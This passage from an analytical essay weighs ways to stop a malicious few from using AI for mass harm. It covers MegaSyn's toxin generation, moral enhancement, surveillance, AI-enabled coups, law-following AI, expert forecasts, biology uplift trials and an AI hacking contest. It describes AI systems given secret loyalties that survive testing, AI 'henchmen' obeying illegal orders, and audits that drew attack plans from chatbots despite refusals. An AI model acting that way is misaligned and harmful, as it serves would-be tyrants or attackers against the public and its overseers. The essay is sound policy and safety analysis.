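One of their cases clearly meets the first two conditions but less clearly meets the last. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed that criterion and ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Chemical attacks are hard to defend against, and punishing the attacker comes too late for the victims. A company that offered such a program only online could block highly toxic results, make exceptions for researchers working on countermeasures, and keep a log for the police.

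But the two researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined attacker could build something similar. Anderljung and Hazell still think it is worth reducing the number of people with the ability. A predicted poison has to be made before it can kill anyone, and they think controls outside AI, such as having chemical synthesis companies screen their orders, probably matter more.

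A very broad restriction could also prevent people from finding a better remedy. Fenton's *The perils of failing to enhance* makes this objection to Persson and Savulescu's 2008 article. Discovering biomedical means of moral enhancement will take a great deal of science, perhaps done by cognitively enhanced scientists. Halting that science for fear of the malicious minority would also halt the search for those means.

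Persson and Savulescu accept that moral enhancement depends on further science, so they wanted research to continue. When Harris made a similar complaint, they replied that it would "hardly be coherent" to call moral enhancement urgent and also recommend a halt to research. Their position is consistent, but it does not remove the danger that Fenton describes. The research would also spread dangerous knowledge, and they give no reason to expect moral enhancement to arrive before the weapons that this knowledge makes possible.

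Fenton also disputes how Persson and Savulescu weigh the stakes. They compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, and think it "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton answers that the gain is small only for people who are already comfortable, and that someone living with disease or failing crops could gain a great deal. She is right, though even a large gain might not justify risking everyone's survival. Her better point is that forgoing scientific progress may also be dangerous, because humanity may need faster science to survive other threats, such as climate change. It is doubtful whether climate change could cause Ultimate Harm, but the same reasoning would apply to a natural pandemic.

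For AI, the objection is much stronger against a general halt than against removing one ability. Medicine would lose little if chatbots could not design nerve agents. Restricting whole models sacrifices more benefits, and Anderljung and Hazell warn that keeping academics away from the most advanced ones could make it harder for society to understand their limitations. Such restrictions could also set back work on shaping AI values, because researchers need capable models to learn how to do it.

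### Freedom and surveillance

Harris objects to moral enhancement mainly because it would take away people's freedom. He quotes the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people who cannot choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right. He would not wish to give up this freedom even to survive, though he admits he might lack the courage to make that choice.

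Persson and Savulescu reply that good people already find some acts unthinkable and are no less free for it. If people can be free even when causes determine what they do, moral enhancement only makes those causes lead to better actions more often. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, no drug can fully determine it either. This reply is convincing when people take the drug willingly, but it does not adequately defend the compulsory treatment that Persson and Savulescu proposed in 2008, because people can reasonably object to someone else changing their motives even if they act freely afterwards.

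The God Machine, a computer imagined by Persson and Savulescu, is far more intrusive. It monitors every person's mental states. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it makes him change his mind or forget the idea without his noticing. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion, so people can still learn from smaller wrongs. Most people would never need its intervention. Harris compared a similar mechanism in one person's brain to a locked room that the person inside is not free to leave, even if he does not know it is locked. Persson and Savulescu reply that if he chooses to stay, he still stays freely.

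Because the machine restricts actions without improving motives, a would-be murderer may decide to kill again the next day, and the machine will have to stop him again. If it breaks down, he can kill. Moral enhancement would have weakened his wish to kill, so he would not need constant supervision.

A filter around an AI model can check each answer and block dangerous ones without changing the model. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a few lines of code.

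Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether something can count as a moral enhancement if it denies people the choice of trying to be good. Persson and Savulescu can agree that the God Machine is not a moral enhancement and still defend it on the grounds that it protects victims. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that critics of moral enhancement have to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than people's acting morally, which is hard to do when the wrong is mass murder.

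The objection hardly applies to shaping the values of AI systems, since a man whose AI model refuses to help him make a poison can still choose to make it. Restricting the model's capabilities also does not interfere with his mind. The greater threat to freedom is what governments might do to enforce a restriction, or to stop attackers if both remedies fail.

Bostrom describes an extreme version, the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings in real time and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that covering everyone at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Since a new technology might give only days of warning, he considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby. He acknowledges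 that even a standby system could make oppression more likely, and he does not judge whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh its dangers.

Like the God Machine, the Panopticon blocks actions and leaves motives alone, but the Panopticon would make mistakes. Suppose that one person in a million is planning mass murder and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. In a population of eight billion, it would flag 80 million innocent people and at most 8,000 plotters, or at least 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To achieve even that ratio, the software could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. Officers could clear most suspects by watching the recordings, but they would have to look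 into a great many private lives.

A narrower restriction can make mass surveillance less necessary. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a DNA synthesis machine. The authorities could then watch the companies and their customers instead of the whole population. Similarly, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can record requests and investigate users who repeatedly make suspicious ones, which affects only its users' privacy. If a dangerous program runs on an old laptop, as MegaSyn did, enforcing a ban on it would mean inspecting private computers. So restriction takes away less freedom when the restricted ability depends on something rare, such as a very large computing centre.

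### Who controls the abilities and the values

Restricting access to a model leaves its dangerous abilities in the hands of the companies and governments that control it, and their members may also be malicious. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how one person or a small group could seize control of a country with AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

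Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse to cooperate. AI systems and robots could replace these people and obey a single leader. A company's chief executive could also give AI systems secret loyalties that survive testing, and an army could then buy them without knowing whom they serve. Both dangers are greater if only a few people can use the most capable AI, because nobody else can check what they are doing or match their power.

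Restrictions that developers adopt for safety could leave a few leaders with access to powerful AI that others lack. A company may keep its best hacking system from the public and most employees, while its chief executive insists on using it without monitoring. Heads of state could demand the same on grounds of national security. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would seize power if they could. If ten people had full access and each had a 1 per cent chance of trying to seize power, there would be a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one would try. By comparison, if one person in a million wants mass death, a random group of ten has only about a one in 100,000 chance of including such a person. Vetting that is good enough to keep out terrorists may still admit people who would try to seize power.

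Someone who stages a coup usually wants people to rule, so a coup would not normally cause Ultimate Harm. But Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could keep a coup's leaders in power indefinitely, and that a coup in the country with the best AI could give its leaders control of the rest of the world.

They want developers to share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, but do not conclude that everyone should have access. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, and would avoid merging all advanced AI development into one project unless that were necessary to reduce other risks. Each additional group can keep watch on the others but also gives thieves another target. A restriction that leaves one person or office in sole control is probably too strict, even if it is the best protection against terrorists.

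Value-shaping could make an AI system refuse to take part in a coup. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their superiors only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A human official may refuse an illegal order, but O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a henchman would be much more willing to obey. Legal action afterwards is often a weak safeguard, because immunity rules protect the state and its agents. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that AI agents obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any official power.

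The proposal is at an early stage, and even O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology only as "plausibly desirable". The proposal also depends on restricting who can change the systems, because a leader who controls the training of a law-abiding agent could retrain it or give it a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend security that holds even against senior executives, and independent audits of the models and their training data.

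Shaping an AI's values also gives whoever chooses them power over everyone who uses the system. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with values. This is plausible in a democracy, because citizens can vote for lawmakers, whereas a company can write a model's values in private. However, laws can be unjust, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that if AI agents enforced the law perfectly, they could obstruct reform and give unprecedented legal power to the people who control them. An agent that only refuses to break the law is less dangerous than one that enforces it on everybody, but it may offer no protection against a government that first makes its abuses legal.

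Persson and Savulescu met the same difficulty when Harris asked who would review the God Machine. They suggested that an elected assembly could decide borderline cases, but that the machine should stop the assembly from ever permitting the killing or torture of innocent people. They noted that democracies can make terrible mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933. Their solution gives the people who write the original list of prohibitions more power than the assembly. This seems acceptable for a short list that nearly everyone supports, including a ban on helping with mass murder. A permanent list that covered political speech or ordinary crime would be much harder to accept.

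### Strengthening society's defences

A third remedy is to make society harder to damage, so that it matters less what AI systems can do or whose orders they follow. Harris favours something like this. He considers science the best hope of self-defence, because it can protect people from natural diseases, asteroids and stupidity as well as from malice. Better defences also avoid several of the drawbacks above. A vaccine, for example, works without anyone having to guess an attacker's intentions.

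Anderljung and Hazell describe some successes in defending against misuse. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them. The American government's website for public comments later added tests to keep out automated submissions. In computer security, defenders can find and repair flaws with the same AI that attackers would use to find and exploit them. If people can write flawless software, defenders could eventually become invulnerable.

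These examples are encouraging, but in each case the successful attacks did little enough damage that people could learn from them. Nobody could learn from Ultimate Harm in this way, and even an engineered pandemic might kill millions before defences improved. Good defences against some weapons may never exist. Anderljung and Hazell mention that nuclear weapons are hard to defend against and that missile defences may make confrontation more likely, which is why countries try to prevent the weapons from spreading. Punishment is no substitute for defence, because the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" would attack even if they were certain to be caught. Attackers can also switch to a weapon that defenders have neglected. Defence alone is therefore a poor answer to the most destructive technologies.

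Defences also take time to build, and restricting AI can provide some of that time. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year, so groups with less money can often match a leading model after one or two years. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop would cost about $12 million after four years and $1.4 million after six. If the computing requirement fell sixfold a year, the ability would cost under $1 million after four years. A restriction therefore provides limited time unless it also covers later developers, who will be more numerous and harder to find.

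A few years may be enough to repair widely used software or develop a vaccine against a known virus, but improving the ventilation of most public buildings would probably take longer. Bostrom recommends speeding up work on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes, which could help against many different attacks. Developers could give the people building such defences early access to a restricted model, since the restriction would otherwise slow their work.

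## Past attacks and expert forecasts

How much protection people need from a malicious minority depends on how many try to kill on a mass scale and what has stopped them so far. If few people want to, AI systems that supply expertise may change little, but if many want to and lack the skill, those systems could remove the main obstacle. Past attacks provide some evidence about which is the case, and experts have tried to forecast what AI will change.

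### Will and skill

Very few of the people who could kill strangers with a car or a gun ever do, so not many can be eager for destruction. But we cannot infer the size of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual from this, because someone who wants to end civilisation may see no point in shooting twenty people and might do nothing until a more powerful weapon became available. Bostrom thinks the residual could plausibly exceed 8,000 people.

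The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of people who wanted destruction on that scale. Nielsen recounts that it began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated and in their twenties and thirties, and some had significant expertise in science and technology. The group predicted that an apocalypse would begin in 1997 with a nuclear conflict between Japan and the United States, and that only an elect, including Aum's members, would survive. After a failed attempt to gain political power in 1990, its top leaders decided to bring about the apocalypse themselves. They set up programmes to develop missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and had enough money to buy a sheep station in Australia, where they prospected for uranium.

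Aum's several attacks with the nerve agent sarin and other chemical and biological weapons killed dozens of people and affected thousands. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police later found enough sarin to kill more than four million. Such figures assume that every lethal dose reaches a different person, which Aum never came close to achieving.

Aum therefore had the will, the money and some trained people, and it still failed. This is reassuring if it failed because of practical obstacles that advice cannot remove, since a lone attacker with a chatbot would face them too. But if Aum was only a few competent decisions away from killing thousands, its failure is alarming, because an expert adviser might have supplied those decisions. One failure is not enough to show how close the group came. Aum's size is also a poor guide to the number of willing killers,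 since most members knew nothing about the weapons.

Nielsen thinks that more people want to end the world than is usually assumed, but that they are often mentally ill and not especially competent. Some skilled attackers seem to have had more limited aims. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States (CTC Sentinel 2026). The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory. If so, he knew far more about anthrax than Aum did, but killed fewer people. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars and gave 751 people food poisoning, but nobody died. By comparison, an accidental leak from a Soviet anthrax programme killed 66 people.

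Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. Statisticians call a distribution thick-tailed if events far larger than usual are unlikely but not astronomically so, and such distributions are hard to extrapolate from. If attacks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, an attack at least as deadly as those of 2001 has about a one in 330 chance of killing a million people or more. If they are a hundred times as rare, the chance is about one in 110,000. With only one attack of that size to go on, nobody can tell from past deaths which figure is closer.

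### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees bet that a single biological attack or accident ("bioterror or bioerror") would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment, so the number of deaths might be far lower. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400 that would go to charity.

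The two men explain their reasoning in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). Building a nuclear weapon takes conspicuous, specialized equipment, while biotechnology needs only small-scale equipment that also has innocent uses. Rees thought that governments and terrorists with specific aims would avoid biological weapons because nobody can predict where a pathogen will spread, but he feared a deranged loner who did not care where it spread. Pinker answered that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. He added that lone geniuses rarely achieve great technical feats, and that mishaps, incompetence, defections and surveillance tend to derail complicated plots.

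Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties in 2020. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Rees and Pinker put off settling. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that in 2022 they agreed Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. None had done so by December 2024, when Pinker wrote in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* (2024) that his winning did not resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6. But most members of a WHO advisory group write in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

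The dispute over Covid concerns an accident, and no deliberate biological attack came close to causing a million casualties. But Rees had also predicted that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing a biological disaster. If he was right, the lack of such an attack suggests that very few capable people want to carry one out. Otherwise, would-be attackers may have lacked the skill, which AI could give them.

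A period this long without such an attack is also weak evidence about rare events. Rees first wrote about the danger in 2002. If the yearly chance of an attack were 5 per cent, the chance of none between 2003 and 2020 would still have been 40 per cent. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, the chance of none would have been 83 per cent.

### Why the past may mislead

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues discuss the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. The record of attacks from a time when expertise was scarce could make the danger look too small, because it leaves out people who wanted to cause a catastrophe but didn't know how and so never tried. If an AI system gave such people a realistic chance, the number of attempts could rise along with the success rate. Both increases would multiply the expected number of successful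 attacks in the model with the factors $N$, $p$, $r$ and $q$.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the attempt rate, the success rate and severity. It considers how more wars involving smaller powers would affect each factor as AI spreads, and expresses the most confidence that the success rate would rise. It also cites a warning that AI could help attackers get past failed experiments, which might have made a difference for Aum.

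Past attacks could also make the danger look too large. People remember the frightening ones, and Aum's interest in exotic weapons was unusual. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the AI threats analysts anticipate remain hypothetical. Good advice from an AI might even steer an attacker away from a biological weapon that would probably fail and back to ordinary explosives. That could mean more deaths in a typical year but no greater chance of a catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, predicts effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important.

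Terrorists do not seem reluctant to use AI. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told her the group had begun using AI years earlier. She describes it as part of their combat and daily operations. This shows that a violent group will adopt AI when it is convenient, but not that the group wants to kill millions or could use AI to do so.

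### What AI experts expect

Because the past is an uncertain guide, researchers have asked experts for probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study had three rounds and covered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. Experts estimated probabilities only for risks within their expertise.

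In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments would continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In the other, they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks that experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
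|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The second row best matches the malicious minority because it covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, though it includes states as well as terrorists. The first row also covers misalignment and accidents. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five still did, and none fell below 5 per cent.

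These figures are high partly because "catastrophic" was defined broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold, since $100 billion spread over a million deaths is only $100,000 per death. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack and one who expected a plague could have given the same answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

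The experts agreed less than the averages suggest. The confidence intervals show how precisely the study estimated the average answer, not how much the experts differed. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8 per cent included the most common choice, the category of weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation followed with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn that their probabilities summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

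A second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, collected forecasts of more specific events in May and June 2026 from AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, and the public 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be either errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation by people ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. But cyberattacks are usually deliberate too, so this ranking does not show that malice is a minor concern.

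The same experts thought a disaster that killed more than a tenth of the world's population was much less likely. Such a disaster would still fall short of Ultimate Harm. They put the chance that AI would cause one by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progressed slowly, and at 5 per cent if by 2030 it could match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

### The first major attack

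The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) focuses more on whose mistakes would make an attack possible than on how likely an attack is. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and look for the causes in advance. The paper examines mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models, and governments, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

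The computer scientist Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, explained its main ideas to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some laws on advanced AI. Casper expects a very large attack to come from either a poorly safeguarded closed model, which the developer runs on its own computers, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. He therefore places responsibility on developers and governments for the choices they are making now, before any attacker appears.

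The prediction is harder to prove wrong than it looks, because only an attack that used a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict it, and after a successful attack hardly anyone would call the model's safeguards good. The prediction would be easier to test if someone rated each model's safeguards beforehand. Some evidence already suggests that closed models are poorly protected. Juelich reports that in November 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The audit suggests that refusals can fail in all four systems, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry out the plans, and the investigators might have found much of the same information elsewhere.

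Casper's prediction covers two different failures. Developers could prevent the first by making refusals more reliable or vetting customers more strictly, but neither measure would help much with an open-weight model.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked how much safeguards would help. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in virology experiments.

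We cannot tell from history which of these numbers is closer to the truth. Eighteen years without such an epidemic would be 95 per cent likely at a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, and 76 per cent likely at 1.5 per cent. Covid may also have been a human-caused epidemic of this size. If there is a 60 per cent chance that it came from a laboratory, as Pinker believes, the expected number of such epidemics in the past eighty years is at least 0.6, or 0.75 per cent a year. That is more than double the experts' baseline, though it concerns accidents rather than attacks.

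The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, also gives the experts' answers about a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the yearly risk there at 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if the most capable models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA had to screen their customers and orders. In the experts' opinion, these safeguards would therefore remove

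$$\frac{1.25 - 0.4}{1.25 - 0.3} \approx 89\%$$

of the risk that AI had added.

This is an encouraging result, but the forecasters had trouble predicting both AI progress and its consequences. Most thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of a trial that measured this help. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists, who knew the work best, guessed 40 per cent, and superforecasters guessed 16 per cent.

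Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter said 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, the median fell only to 0.2 per cent. That small change is reasonable because the trial tested only one step towards an epidemic, but it also means that most of the estimate rests on beliefs the trial could not test.

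None of these surveys gives a good reason to prefer either restricting capabilities or shaping values. The fall to 0.4 per cent in the 2025 survey combines the effects of three measures. Keeping models closed restricts access, protection against jailbreaks helps refusals work, and screening DNA orders can stop an attacker whichever AI he used. Saeri and colleagues specified the measures even less precisely, so one expert may have imagined better alignment training and another stricter security for model weights. To compare the two approaches, forecasters would have to estimate separately the risk from a closed model that helps any vetted customer and the risk from an open-weight model that refuses harmful requests until someone retrains it.

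## Experiments on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

The danger AI adds by helping the malicious minority depends on how much more they can do with it than without it. Forecasters have mostly had to guess at this difference, but experimenters can measure part of it. In biology, they have tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In computer security, they can also have AI systems attack and defend the same machines.

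### What an uplift trial measures

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group access to AI, and compare how many people in each succeed at a task. The comparison group should have whatever a real attacker would have without AI, which usually means the internet. The task is a harmless proxy, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Researchers may measure finished products, test scores or progress through intermediate steps. A large effect on test scores is weaker evidence of danger than a large effect on finished products, because an attacker needs the product.

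The size of the uplift also limits what either remedy can achieve. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by $u$, then denying attackers its help, whether by refusal or by restriction, removes a share

$$1 - \frac{1}{u}$$

of the risk they would pose with it. That is 29 per cent if $u$ is 1.4, half if $u$ is 2, and 90 per cent if $u$ is 10. The formula assumes that the same people would attack with or without AI. If AI also encourages more people to try, denying it to them removes more of the risk.

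### Novices in the laboratory

Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict the result of the largest public experiment of this kind. In that trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked alone and without instructions on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

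Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

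Other outcomes were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers monitored 22 steps across all the tasks, and all but one were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the others. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after learning how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is probably the trial's best single estimate.

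Small gains on each task could also compound over a project. If each of three tasks became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, completing all three would become 2.9 times as likely. That is slightly above the top of the interval for the core tasks, but nine successes are too few to test the idea properly.

The volunteers' experience suggests why AI helped so little. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not be able to spot such mistakes. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

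AI helped novices much more when they only had to answer questions or write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial conducted entirely on computers, novices with AI answered correctly over 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but this is a ratio of odds, and the group's accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the AI group scored 0.534 and the internet-only group 0.582.

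The two trials are consistent, because someone can learn to answer a question about an experiment without being able to carry it out. Only the laboratory trial tested both abilities together. Earlier laboratory studies do little to show how wide the gap between them is. Hong and colleagues mention several, including one that Anthropic reported in 2025, and note that they were very small, short or both.

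### Newer models and more skilled users

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out, so for most of the trial the volunteers used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. By late 2026 these were several generations old. The range of up to 2.62 describes those volunteers using those models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

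Newer models are likely to remove only some of the obstacles. A better model can stop recommending the wrong DNA sequence, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology models that already make fewer such errors. It is less clear that a better model can give someone steady hands or the ability to recognise unhealthy cells, although AI that watches through a camera might help. Users are also becoming more experienced. Forty per cent of the volunteers with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine.

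The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would not have these advantages, and might fail even with a model that had helped at every step of the trial. But AI might also help with the parts that the trial left out, and the trial could not detect that.

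Trials of novices may also miss the people who would benefit most. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It associated them with "state actors of concern", who routinely got round its access controls. Trained researchers already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, and they can recognise a wrong answer. But there are far fewer trained researchers than novices, and Persson and Savulescu were writing about a tiny immoral fraction of humanity, not state laboratories.

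Bettelheim and Owens also mention a survey in which 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Another laboratory trial with current models would be more useful than another survey, particularly if it included people with some training and enough volunteers to detect a doubling of the odds.

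Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much AI helps attackers. The same models may also help defenders design vaccines or recognise an outbreak, and neither trial compared the two effects. AI could therefore help attackers substantially and still help defenders more.

### A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders

Computer security is easier to test from both sides, because a simulated break-in harms nobody and takes little time. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on a commercial platform for hacking contests. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to protect its own computer and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The matches produced 46 results for each side:

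| What the agent achieved | Number out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders' lead in the first two rows was statistically significant, but it disappeared once they also had to keep the computer's services running. Of the 25 defenders that repaired something, 14 failed to keep the services running. Attackers led slightly when defence was measured more strictly, but that lead was not statistically significant.

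Balassone and colleagues treat this as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers, but it is fairly weak evidence. With 46 results on each side, only a large difference would have been significant, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the sides were equal. The measures are also not opposites, because an attacker can fail through incompetence while the defender does nothing, and the strictest measure does not count that as a success for the defence. Mostly, neither side achieved much in a quarter of an hour. Thirty-three of the 46 computers were never broken into, twelve matches ended in draws, and only three teams won by capturing the files that attackers were supposed to steal.

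The contest also gave the defenders full control of their computers from the start, while the attackers knew only an address. This is realistic, but it makes the rates hard to compare. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt such tools. These issues don't make the counts wrong. The drop from 25 to 11 is probably the most useful result, because it concerns only the defenders and shows how often they damaged what they were trying to protect.

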